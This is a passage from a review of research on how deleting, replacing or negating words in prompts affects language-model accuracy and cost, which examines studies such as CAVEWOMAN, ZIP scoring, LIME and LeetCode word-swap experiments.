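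The instructions in the clipped-style experiment told the model to finish with a line giving just the answer, but those in the filtering experiment did not. Without this formatting instruction, both models scored much lower on GSM8K, although neither had become worse at arithmetic. Given complete questions and no restriction on style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.1% with the instruction and 36.2% without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 95.1% and 22.4%.

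This undermines one of the paper's main comparisons. For each model, Adeyemi and colleagues divide accuracy with clipped replies by accuracy with telegraphic questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 93.2% and 34.4% over the five benchmarks, a ratio of 2.71. They interpret this as a sign that the model copes much better with restrictions on its output than on its input. But with nothing deleted and no clipped style, the averages are 90.8% and 43.9%. That already gives a ratio of 2.1, so most of the 2.71 has nothing to do with function words.

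The limit on reply length also fell with each filter, from 400 tokens for full questions to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20. Under these limits, Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to CommonsenseQA averaged 170, 192, 181, 147 and 20 tokens. An average of 147 under a limit of 150 means that nearly every reply reached the limit, and a model that explains before it answers may never have reached its answer. Because the model also had less room to reply at each step, a change in accuracy from one filter to the next can't be attributed to the deleted words alone, although Adeyemi and colleagues call it "attributable to the words removed at that step".

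Another problem is that the filters seem to have changed the answer options in the multiple-choice benchmarks as well as the questions. The adjective filter would then delete an option such as "fragile", and the 15-word cut would remove most of the options. Adeyemi and colleagues say that their filters keep the option letters "by construction", but the published rules make no exception for them. If the tagger tagged a lone "A" as an article, the telegraphic filter would delete it. That could explain part of GPT-5.4's 34-point drop on ARC-Easy.

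Option letters are key task words in multiple-choice prompts, even though they carry almost no meaning. Adeyemi and colleagues also tried LLMLingua-2, a classifier trained to delete the tokens a model can best do without. When set to keep half the tokens, it deleted the option letters, and accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to 6 or 7% for all three models they tested.

LLMLingua-2 did better when set to keep 80% of the tokens, roughly as many as the telegraphic filter keeps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then scored 66% on GSM8K, against 46.8% with the telegraphic filter and 77.4% with the full question. The researchers call the two methods comparable, but the 19-point gap suggests that function words were a poor choice to delete. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, so it needs repeating.

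There is also some doubt about which models were tested. The price list gives the address of the model called GPT-5.4 as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which is the original GPT-5 of August 2025. The address for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a date in September 2025, although the paper cites a system card from 2026.

The best evidence in *CAVEWOMAN* comes from the telegraphic filter on GSM8K and BoolQ, for models that scored above 80% on the full questions. Accuracy can't be higher than the share of readable replies, so the program must have read most of these models' replies to the full questions. Among these models, the GPT and Claude models lost about 6 to 15 points without function words. This loss is moderate, and the lower limit on reply length may account for a little of it.

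### Why shorter prompts can cost more

Adeyemi and colleagues found that the telegraphic filter raised the cost of a question on three of the four commercial models. For GPT-5.4, the average prompt shrank by 15.3 tokens and the average output grew by 18.0. At the listed prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the change in dollars per million questions is

$$-15.3 \times 1.25 + 18.0 \times 10 = -19.1 + 180.0 = +160.9$$

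They report this as an increase of 15.4%, which implies a cost of about $1,045 per million questions before filtering. The increase was 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o's replies hardly changed in length, and its cost fell by 2.6%.

The researchers' explanation is that models compensate for a shorter prompt with a longer answer. This may not be quite right for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI also charges for reasoning that users never see. In the experiment with clipped replies, GPT-5.4's billed output was about three times as long as the visible text. The extra 18 tokens could be mostly hidden reasoning about what the question meant.

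Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, give a general condition for breaking even. Let *I* and *O* be the number of tokens in the original prompt and reply, *r* the share of the prompt that remains, and *ρ* the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. Shortening the prompt saves money only if

$$\frac{O_{\text{new}}}{O} < 1 + \frac{(1-r)\,I}{\rho\,O}$$

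Deleting half of a prompt saves money only if the reply grows by less than 5%, assuming the prompt is half as long as the reply and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. For GPT-5.4 in *CAVEWOMAN*, an output token cost eight times as much as an input token, so the 15.3 input tokens saved would have paid for only 1.9 more output tokens.

Johnson and Lee also ran a randomized trial with 358 successful runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts were instructions that automated agents had written for one another on a platform belonging to Plexor Labs, where Johnson works. Keeping about half of each prompt cut the total cost by 27.9%. Keeping a fifth raised it by 1.8%, and replies were about 3% longer on average. The second result implies that the prompts made up only 1 or 2% of the total cost, so nearly all of the 27.9% saving must have come from shorter replies. Costs varied so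 widely between runs that some of the saving may be due to chance.

Replies can grow far more than this when a deletion removes the task itself. Johnson and Lee cite an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek-Chat's replies grew from an average of 21 tokens to 798 after its prompts were cut to 30% of their length. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) explains this growth by where the task appears in the prompt. Prompts in MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, are about 30 tokens long, and the first eight are a preamble, so a program that keeps only the first nine tokens deletes the task. In HumanEval, another programming benchmark, the prompt opens with the name and inputs of the function to write, so the same cut leaves some information about the task.

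Providers' discounts on repeated text reduce the savings further. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) found that agents working on software bugs with about 60% of the usual tokens still cost 71 to 95% of the usual amount. The study assumes a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed, and an agent that keeps editing its prompt loses some of that discount.

### Eleven kinds of task without stop words

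Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about deleting words. Chokshi edited 1,242 prompts in various ways and compared GPT-4o-mini's reply to each edited prompt with its reply to the original. The prompts came from real chatbot conversations, a collection of written instructions and three benchmarks.

The study uses six measures of similarity between replies and reports no accuracy figures. Chokshi relies most on cosine similarity, which compares the overall meaning of two replies, and BERTScore, which matches them token by token. Both equal 1 for identical texts.

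| Edit to the prompt | Tokens saved | Cosine similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.9% | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Remove filler words ("basically", "really") | 2.2% | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Reduce words to their dictionary form | 0.5% | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| Remove articles, auxiliary and modal verbs | 12.2% | 0.907 | 0.937 |
| Remove stop words | 29.6% | 0.857 | 0.913 |
| Keep mainly content words | 35.2% | 0.847 | 0.910 |
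| Replace long words with shorter synonyms | 0.2% | 0.808 | 0.909 |
| All of these and others | 40.3% | 0.728 | 0.876 |

The control shows how much replies vary when the prompt hardly changes (the 0.9% probably comes from tidying up spaces and punctuation). Removing stop words clearly changed the replies more than this.

Replacing long content words with supposed synonyms changed the replies more than deleting nearly a third of the prompt did, and it saved almost no tokens. The synonyms were often poor, such as "family" for "house", so this doesn't show that models are sensitive to word choice, but it suggests that GPT-4o-mini can fill in a missing "the" more easily than it can recover "house" from "family".

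Chokshi also breaks down the results by task for a combination of edits that is nearly the same as removing stop words.

| Task | Tokens saved | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 32.5% | 0.916 |
| Summarizing | 27.7% | 0.911 |
| Classification | 17.2% | 0.909 |
| Mathematics | 30.2% | 0.909 |
| General questions | 34.5% | 0.903 |
| Code | 26.3% | 0.884 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 28.0% | 0.863 |
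| Factual multiple choice (MMLU) | 28.9% | 0.863 |
| Extracting information | 25.6% | 0.846 |
| Creative writing | 36.0% | 0.834 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 34.8% | 0.674 |

The task in HellaSwag is to identify the most plausible continuation of a short text, and Chokshi attributes its low score to the loss of small words that specify the situation. That may be true, but the study has no separate control for each task, so it cannot rule out that replies to HellaSwag vary more than replies to other tasks even when the prompt stays the same.

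### Why the two studies disagree

High similarity doesn't mean that an answer is still right. Two worked solutions to an arithmetic problem can use almost the same words but end in different numbers, and they would still score as similar on both of Chokshi's main measures. Chokshi writes that GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer to mathematical problems "in the large majority of cases", but never checked the answers. The check would be easy, since 300 of the prompts come from benchmarks with known answers and Chokshi saved every reply.

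*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to score the importance of each token and kept the top 80, 60 or 50%. With Llama-3 8B, classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.9% with the full text to 94.2%, 94.2% and 92.1%, but accuracy on mathematical reasoning fell from 78.6% to 50.0%, 24.3% and 14.6%. The larger Llama-3 70B did little better on mathematics, falling from 91.9% to 23.1% with half the tokens. The difference between tasks may arise because a text usually contains several clues to its category, whereas an arithmetic problem may mention each quantity only once.

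Chokshi also protected negations and question words such as "why" and "how many", because removing them could change the meaning. Even the version that keeps mainly content words retains these and adjectives, all of which the keyword filter in *CAVEWOMAN* deletes. Chokshi's stop list still includes "before", "after", "more" and "only", so the safeguards are incomplete, but they prevent the worst losses. Chokshi also didn't lower the limit on the length of GPT-4o-mini's replies as the prompts got shorter.

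Given these differences, the studies don't contradict each other much. GPT-4o lost 15 points on GSM8K without function words, and GPT-4o-mini could have lost as many in Chokshi's study without the similarity scores showing it. Chokshi's recommendation to remove stop words is reasonable for casual questions, where a slightly different reply is fine. For arithmetic, the accuracy figures in the other two studies are a better guide.

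### Pruning worked examples

The filters in *CAVEWOMAN* select words by grammatical class, on the assumption that class is a good guide to which words a model needs. In *DiffuMask*, Zheng, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead chose deletions by testing how they affected a model's answers. They started with prompts containing up to 32 worked arithmetic problems and had a program delete whole problems and then single tokens, as long as Llama-3.1-8B kept answering new problems about as well. They then trained a second model, DiffuMask, to imitate these deletions, which cut the time per prompt from about a day to under a minute.

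DiffuMask cut the prompts from 5,399 tokens to 1,114 on average, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.5% to 77.1%. Zheng and colleagues compared the deleted words with the original prompts in ten random samples from three datasets. DiffuMask had deleted nouns, verbs, articles and prepositions in close to their original proportions. The main exceptions were in one dataset, where it removed more punctuation and kept more verbs.

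These prompts contained far more examples than the model needed, so the results don't show that function words matter to it as much as content words do. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues got 73.4% with a single worked problem of 183 tokens and 74.9% with all 32. When one example is nearly as effective as 32, a program can delete almost any kind of word from the other 31 with little effect on the score. The finding applies to surplus examples and is weak evidence about a one-sentence instruction in which each word appears once.

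It still mattered which tokens were deleted. Llama scored 60.9% with prompts randomly pruned to about the length of DiffuMask's, and 75.7% with a shorter prompt of five intact examples (857 tokens). The two scores come from different sets of GSM8K problems, but the gap is large.

### Lost connectives and severed phrases

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Telegraph English* that deleting tokens one at a time does so much damage because it can separate a number from its unit or a noun from the word that describes it. It can also remove a connective such as "therefore" or "in contrast to", so the model has to infer how the remaining statements are related. In the example of Janet's muffins, the telegraphic filter keeps the "four" but deletes the "with" that connects it to the baking.

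Arbuzov and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages as short lines with symbols for the connections, such as an arrow for "causes". Other models then answered multiple-choice questions about the passages, using either the rewritten text or text shortened by LLMLingua-2, which only deletes tokens. The two methods scored almost the same on questions about main points, with GPT-4.1 getting 99.1% right with the rewritten text and 99.0% with LLMLingua-2's. On questions about fine details, GPT-4o got 96.5% right with the rewritten text and 93.3% with LLMLingua-2's, while GPT-4o-mini got 84.3% and 82.0%.

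This comparison gives the rewritten text an advantage, because it kept 58.5% of the tokens on average while LLMLingua-2 kept 50%. GPT-4o-mini lost 11.8 points on fine details when LLMLingua-2 kept half the tokens and about 21 when it kept a third. At that rate, the extra 8.5% of the text might be worth two points or more, about the whole of the rewritten text's lead on GPT-4o-mini. Its 3.2-point lead on GPT-4o is harder to explain this way.

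Arbuzov and colleagues also did not test connectives separately. The rewritten text differs from LLMLingua-2's in symbols, layout and length, and any of these could have helped. *CAVEWOMAN* doesn't isolate the effect of connectives either, because its first filter removes conjunctions, prepositions and articles together and keeps "therefore", which the tagger treats as an adverb. A direct test would delete only the connectives from a passage, delete the same number of other function words from a copy, and compare the answers.

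One error that Arbuzov and colleagues describe came from deleting a word that wasn't a connective. A contract set a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice, and the rewritten version gave it as "30D-AFTER-NOTICE". This kept the number, its unit and the order of events but dropped the word "calendar", and the question was whether the deadline was in calendar days or business days.

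## Scoring the importance of each word in a prompt

Deleting every preposition from a prompt shows how much prepositions matter on average, but not which ones the task depends on. Other researchers edit one word at a time and score each word by how much the reply changes. These scores measure a word's influence, which is not quite the same as its relevance. A word may influence the answer because the task depends on it, or because the model had so little confidence in its answer that almost any edit would have changed it.

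### The ZIP score

Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, studied phrases such as "Let's think step-by-step", which people add to a question hoping for a better answer. They wanted to know whether "think" or "step-by-step" affects the answer more. Their ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation) applies to prompts without worked examples.

To score a word, they make several variants of the prompt. Some replace the word with a synonym, some replace it with a related word, and one leaves it out. After filtering out unsuitable variants, they give the rest to the model with each test question and compare the answers with those to the original prompt. If there are *n* comparisons for the word *w*, and *c* is 1 when the answer changed and 0 when it didn't, the score is

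$$\text{ZIP}(w) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The worked example scores "breath" in a prompt that tells the model to take a deep breath. Altering the word changes one of two answers, so "breath" scores 50. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so ZIP measures only how often altering a single word changes the model's answer.

A model's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't, so Gohari Sadr and colleagues run the original prompt repeatedly and call a word significant only if editing it changes the answer clearly more often than repetition does. This check is necessary, but it doesn't catch all instability. A model that always selects its most probable token can give the same answer ten times in a row even when two answers are almost tied, and then switch after any edit. Editing a word that clearly doesn't matter would be a better control.

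### LIME and the prompts with a known key word

Researchers usually can't check a word's score, because nobody knows how important the word really is. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore wrote 20 prompts in which one word obviously determines the reply, such as "Say the word green". ZIP gave the intended word the highest score in 18 of the 20 prompts, and an older method called LIME did so in 12.

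Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain the output of any classifier. It deletes random sets of words from a text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple formula that adds up a weight for each word still present. The weights are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f(z)* is the classifier's output for the shortened text *z*, *g(z)* is the formula's prediction, and *π(z)* gives more influence to texts that are closer to the original. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits how many words can have a weight.

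LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on surface cues even when its accuracy is high. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

On the 20 prompts, LIME sometimes gave its highest score to a verb such as "Print" instead of the key word. LIME only deletes words, and deleting "Print" did change the output. A model that receives just "the word green" may well explain what green means. ZIP also deletes the verb once, but its other variants of the prompt replace the verb with words like "write", which should leave the reply unchanged. With two replacements and one deletion for each word, "Print" might score 33 and "green" 100.

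LIME's result is defensible, because removing "print" matters much more than replacing it with another verb. The test favours ZIP because the test's designers had replacement in mind when they chose the key words. Twenty short prompts is also a small sample.

Methods that delete one word at a time can also underrate words that repeat an instruction. In "Reply in French. Use only French.", deleting just one "French" would probably change nothing, so both would get a low score even though the model is following them. LIME deletes several words at once and will sometimes remove both, but its formula only adds up a weight for each word, so it can't represent the fact that either word is enough.

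### "Think" and "step-by-step"

In the main experiment, Gohari Sadr and colleagues scored the words of seven widely used prompts on four models, using 150 items from each dataset. "Step-by-step" tended to matter more on mathematical problems and "think" more on other reasoning tasks. At that sample size, a score of 10 has a margin of error of up to about five points, so small differences between the two words' scores are weak evidence that one matters more.

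Nouns made up between 47.4% and 65.9% of the significant words, depending on the model. This figure depends partly on how many nouns the seven prompts contain, so it doesn't by itself show that content words matter most. A better measure would compare the share of nouns that were significant with the same share for verbs and function words.

Fifteen people also judged which words were important, and the commercial models' scores matched their judgments more closely than the open models' scores did. This agreement is a weak check on ZIP, because people can say which words carry meaning for a reader but have no special insight into which ones change a model's answers.

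Scores were higher on tasks where the models did worse. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this to mean that prompts have the most effect where models struggle. Each prompt's correlation rests on only three datasets, and by chance alone, the scores for three datasets would fall in exactly the reverse order of performance one time in six. Even if the pattern is real, it may only reflect guessing, which raises the flip rate for every word.

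A high score also means different things in the two experiments. Replacing "green" with "blue" in "Say the word green" should change the reply, so a high score for "green" shows that the model responded to the word. Replacing "think" with "reason" in front of an arithmetic problem should not change the answer, because the problem is the same. A high score for "think" is therefore closer to what Le and colleagues measured with FR(0), the rate of changes that should not have happened. ZIP's success on the 20 prompts shows that it can find a key task word, but not that "think" is one.

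Most of the prompts are general encouragements that don't describe the task, so the scores are a poor guide to the words in an instruction like the one about French cities. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models often reason at length without being told to, and may be less affected by such phrases.

### Scores based on probability

A count of changed answers misses any edit that makes an answer less likely without replacing it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores a prompt token by how much its presence raises the probability of the reply the model gave. For a reply *r*, a prompt *p* and a token *t*, the score is

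$$A_t = \log\frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ without } t)}$$

If removing the token halves the probability of the reply, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If removing it makes the reply more probable, the score is negative. This score is more sensitive than ZIP, but it requires the model's probabilities, while ZIP requires only its replies. It also depends on the exact wording of the reply, so a token can score highly even if it affects only how the model phrases its answer.

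Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, applied nearly the same score to newer models, two from the Qwen-3.5 family and two from Gemma-3. They divided the score by the number of tokens in the reply and ignored its sign. They then asked each model whether its reply depended on the prompt words whose removal had changed the probability of each reply token by roughly 10% or more on average. The model's answer was no for 9.1% to 68.0% of these words, depending on the model and benchmark.

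That result is less striking than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues told the model in the question that common function words are "almost always filler" and that numbers almost always matter. They acknowledge this and did not try a neutral version of the question.

They also scored words in the models' own reasoning, where removing one minor word can change a prediction. In a passage on whether something is harmless, Qwen-3.5-4B's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an "and" 17 words earlier lowered that to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. The prediction changed mainly because no word had a high probability to begin with.

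A further experiment gives better evidence that influence and relevance differ. Jiang and colleagues erased the model's stored representation of one prompt word, left the text unchanged, and had the model answer again. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Word erased | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Highest-scoring word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Random candidate | 73.5% | 84.2% |
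| Highest-scoring word the model called relevant | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Highest-scoring word the model called irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Erasing the highest-scoring word greatly reduced accuracy, probably because it was often a number the calculation needed. Erasing the highest-scoring of the words the model called irrelevant, usually a connective, pronoun, determiner or negation, improved accuracy. Both kinds of word strongly influenced the reply, but the second kind seems to have made it less accurate.

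Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's judgement of which words are relevant, but the figures don't fit that explanation. The model always calls the highest-scoring word either relevant or irrelevant, so on each question erasing that word should give the same result as one of the last two rows. Even if those rows had no errors in common, Qwen should score at least 52.9%, but it scored 44.2%. The rows must therefore have used different lists of candidate words. The paper mentions a "numeric guard", which probably prevented numbers from being erased in the last two rows but not in the second. If so, a simple rule against erasing numbers accounts for much of the difference.

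The gain for Qwen is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test five times on 300 questions, with some randomness in the replies, Qwen's gain shrank from 8.9 points to 5.5, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 1.3 to 3.5.

### More specific and less specific words

In the master's thesis *Prompt Engineering*, Schreiter (2024) tested whether precise vocabulary helps in prompts as it does between specialists. A doctor who writes "sepsis", for example, tells a colleague more than one who writes "infection". Schreiter replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives in benchmark questions, one class at a time, with words of low, intermediate or high specificity. He replaced a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable words in each class. The questions covered science, mathematics, law and medicine, and the models ranged from Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) to Mistral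 Large 2 (123 billion).

The replacements came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs in trees from general to specific. Schreiter's formula for the specificity of a word is

$$S = d + \log\frac{1+n}{N} - \log l$$

where *d* is its distance from the top of the tree, *n* the number of more specific terms below it, *N* the size of the tree and *l* the number of senses the word has. The sign of the middle term looks like a misprint. As written, it raises the score of general words, and no word could score higher than its depth in the tree. The average noun score of 21.37 would then require more levels than WordNet's noun tree has.

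Mistral Large 2 had the largest drop. Its accuracy fell by 0.154 when Schreiter replaced all the nouns with less specific ones, a figure he describes as relative to its score on the original questions. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by 0.117 when he replaced all the nouns with more specific ones. Since accuracy fell in both directions, replacing the nouns probably did more harm than changing how specific they were.

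Schreiter's own examples support this. In a question about a dog breeder who lied about a puppy's breed, the buyer discovers that "the representation was false", which becomes "the psychosexuality was false" in the less specific version. In the more specific version, the basset hound becomes a "basset greyhound", and the question is which legal "atomism" would best decide "this humiliation". Before the replacement, a language model chose the intended sense of each word, and it was right 79% of the time in a small-sample check. If its errors are independent, all five senses would be right in only about 31% of questions with five replaced nouns. A drop of 15% on questions this damaged suggests that Mistral Large 2 recovered quite a lot of the meaning from the surrounding words.

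Schreiter also correlated specificity with accuracy for each model, benchmark and word class. Only 5 of the 24 correlations were significant, and all 5 were negative. Four involved verbs, and three of those were on GSM8K. More specific verbs may therefore make arithmetic problems harder. But each correlation was calculated from ten averages, and a badly chosen verb can spoil a problem as easily as a badly chosen noun.

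The thesis also recommends a range of specificity, roughly 17.7 to 19.7 for nouns. Schreiter found it by looking for the level with the most correct answers, not the highest share of correct answers. The recommendation has no real support, because most questions have moderate specificity and the count would peak there even if specificity made no difference.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that prompts with specialist terms and explicit statements of what to do are less sensitive to changes in their other words. A program that rewrote prompts in this way reduced the variance of performance in code generation by 40.7%. This is compatible with Schreiter's failure to find a gain in accuracy, because performance can become more consistent without improving. The result suggests that a word's importance depends on the rest of the prompt, and that changing a word has less effect when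 a specialist term elsewhere already specifies the task.

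## Swapping words that change the task, and adding or removing "not"

Experiments that change a key task word, such as "largest" or "not", give the most direct evidence that models overlook words, including some from 2026 commercial models. Several of the results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the original task is famous or another part of the prompt contradicts the new word. Adding "not" can also change a model's internal processing without changing its answer.

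### Coding problems with one word swapped

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, used 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each problem describes a function to write, gives its name and inputs, and comes with tests that a correct program should pass. The researchers edited the descriptions in three ways, repeating each kind of edit up to ten times on the same description so that the changes accumulated. They deleted 10% of the remaining words, swapped a pivotal word (such as "max" for "min"), or replaced an ordinary noun with an obscure technical term. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the swaps and the technical terms, following instructions to change one word of an exam question so subtly that students who had memorised the old answer would get it wrong.

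Ismailov and Asanova had six models write 11,853 programs and ran each one on the tests for the *original* problem. If a program passes these tests after "max" has become "min", the model has presumably solved the old problem and ignored the new word. They counted a failure as a sign that the model had adapted. They repeated the experiment with the function's name replaced by "solved", because a name like "maxDepth" reveals the task by itself. The table shows the share of programs that passed the original tests.

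| Edit to the description | Function name shown | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 85% | 65% |
| Insert technical terms | 56% | 46% |
| Swap pivotal words | 46% | 34% |

With the name visible, 54% of programs failed the old tests after a swap, so by this measure the models adapted just over half the time. Deleting words barely changed the failure rate, which was 8 to 15% on the unedited problems. These results suggest that models rebuild a familiar problem from the remaining words and often restore a word that someone changed on purpose.

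The 54% is only a rough measure of adaptation. A broken program also fails the old tests, and so would some programs written for the unedited problem. A correctly adapted program could also pass them, because nobody checked that each swap changed the correct output, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some new problems may be compatible with the old tests. They also present the figure as the effect of a single swap, although it is an average over up to ten accumulated swaps. By the tenth step, fewer than 30% of most models' programs passed.

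The published counts also cast doubt on the average for swaps. For deletions, each model wrote 549 programs with the name shown. Fifty problems with ten steps each give only 500, so the total must include programs for unedited descriptions. If the average for swaps also includes such programs, the models adapted to about 60% of the edited descriptions.

Hiding the function name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 20 points. A lower rate is good for swaps, because it means more models noticed the change, but bad for deletions, because it means fewer could recover the task. The size of the effect on swaps is uncertain. The averages differ by 12 points, but Ismailov and Asanova estimate a gap of only 3 to 6 points when they compare the two conditions step by step.

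Three of the six models (o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking) reason at length before they answer. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran these models only with the name hidden and didn't test them on deletions. The reasoning models passed the old tests more often than the others, by 4.0 points after technical terms and by 1.6 points after swaps, though the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance. Reasoning therefore didn't help these models notice a changed word. Technical terms did change their written reasoning, but more than half of the explanations that clearly differed from the original came with a program that still passed the old tests.

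### From "characters" to "phonemes"

Ismailov and Asanova show the effect of technical terms using a problem that asks for the number of segments in a string. A segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces, so "Hello, my name is John" has five. The edits replaced "characters" with "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes". All six models still split the text at spaces and counted the pieces, and every program passed the original tests. The researchers call this a full regression to the known task.

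But these edits hardly change the correct answer. The definition depends on where the spaces are, so "Hello," is a single run whether it consists of characters, glyphs (printed shapes) or graphemes (units of writing). Phonemes (speech sounds) would give a different count only in odd cases. For example, "rock - paper" has three runs of characters but arguably two of phonemes, because a lone dash has no sound. A human programmer would probably also split the text at the spaces, perhaps after asking what the user meant by phonemes.

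If other technical terms were as harmless as these, the 56% pass rate includes some models that solved the new problem correctly, and it is less suspicious that reasoning models changed their explanations but kept their programs. Swaps such as "max" for "min" are much better evidence, since they clearly change what the program should return.

### How much of the description was left

According to Ismailov and Asanova, models still passed 85% of the time after losing 90% of the description. This doesn't follow from their procedure. Deleting 10% of the *remaining* words ten times leaves

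$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or about 35% of the words, which is more than three times as many as they state. They also report that with the name hidden, the pass rate collapsed only after at least 80% of the words had gone, but ten such deletions remove only 65%. If they meant the eighth step, 43% of the words were still there.

The deletions also spared punctuation and code. A prompt missing two thirds of its description would still include the function's name, the names of its inputs and the type of value it should return. For many LeetCode problems, this is enough for an experienced programmer to guess the task. The result shows that models can do without much of a description, but only when the rest of the prompt contains the same information as the missing words.

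### Famous problems and contradictory prompts

LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so the models had probably seen many of the 50 in training. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) shows how strongly this can affect coding tests. It covers 992 puzzles from Project Euler, a public collection of puzzles with numerical answers. The models it tested sometimes wrote programs that returned a number without calculating it. For the first 100 puzzles, which are widely discussed online, 44.3% of these numbers matched the published answer, compared with 0.1% from puzzle 401 onward.

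Comparing the text of a program with published solutions won't always reveal that a model has memorised it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a program from the training data that identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits. OLMo-3-32B wrote a program that shared almost no text with this one but gave the same result on nine of ten inputs, while a comparison model matched none.

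Ismailov and Asanova treat insensitivity to an edit as a sign that a model has relied on a memorised solution. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, in which high sensitivity to edits suggests memorisation or a gap in knowledge. Both could be right about different cases, since a model that has memorised one exact wording may fail when the wording changes, while one that has seen a problem in hundreds of versions may recognise it in almost any form. *Learned or Memorized?* leaves edits that change the meaning to future work, so it doesn't show which happens after a swap.

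Memorisation can also make a model appear to read instructions carefully. LeetCode has one problem about the maximum depth of a tree (a branching data structure) and another about the minimum depth. When "maximum" is changed to "minimum", a model can switch from one memorised solution to the other. It then uses the word only to choose between two familiar tasks, and it might do worse if the swap produced an unpublished problem. Ismailov and Asanova tested only existing problems. Running the same swaps on newly written ones would separate memorisation from a general failure to read.

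Keeping the original task can also be sensible when most of the prompt still fits it. A prompt that asks for the minimum depth but names the function "maxDepth" contradicts itself, and the description may contain other words that fit only the original problem. A programmer would ask which version the user wanted, but the models had to return a program, so they could only guess which word was the mistake.

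Contradictory names account for some of the unchanged programs but probably not most. If they were the main cause, hiding them should have made nearly all models adapt, yet 34% of programs still passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova hid only the function's name, not its inputs, so some contradictions would have remained, but a third of programs is still a lot for a change as plain as "max" to "min".

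### The same answer with and without "not"

Adding "not" to a question is a simpler test because it reverses the condition and leaves every other word in place. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six benchmarks about facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and the negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For only the questions a model had first answered correctly, the researchers recorded how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

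| Model | Same answer under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

These rates are very high for such an easy test. Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question, so a program that named cities at random would almost never fail. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always stayed in the right category, such as by naming another city. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, but the two commercial models did no better than the best open ones.

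The questions are strange, however. Few people would ask for a city that isn't the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones, and they didn't test the questions on people. In the earlier study by Webson and colleagues, people answered misleading questions as written, so they would probably name a city other than Madrid here.

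Models do much better when negation is clearly the point of the task. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models small logic programs along with rules for what "not" should mean in them. None of the three frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol on 262 problems, contradicted the rules in the reasoning the researchers could audit. Open models did worse. The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", and as the separate word "not". A failure on "What is not the capital of Spain?" therefore doesn't show that a model can't process negation in general.

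Two patterns in the results of Yoon and colleagues make the typo explanation less likely. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although confidence that Madrid is the capital should make Madrid easier to avoid. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions, so one that tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that isn't a capital is especially likely to fail when the question is about France. In one comparison, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its favourite was a different answer, but only 34.2% of the time when its favourite was the one it had to avoid. If models were correcting a presumed typo, they shouldn't do so more often for their favourite answers.

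### What happens to "not" inside a model

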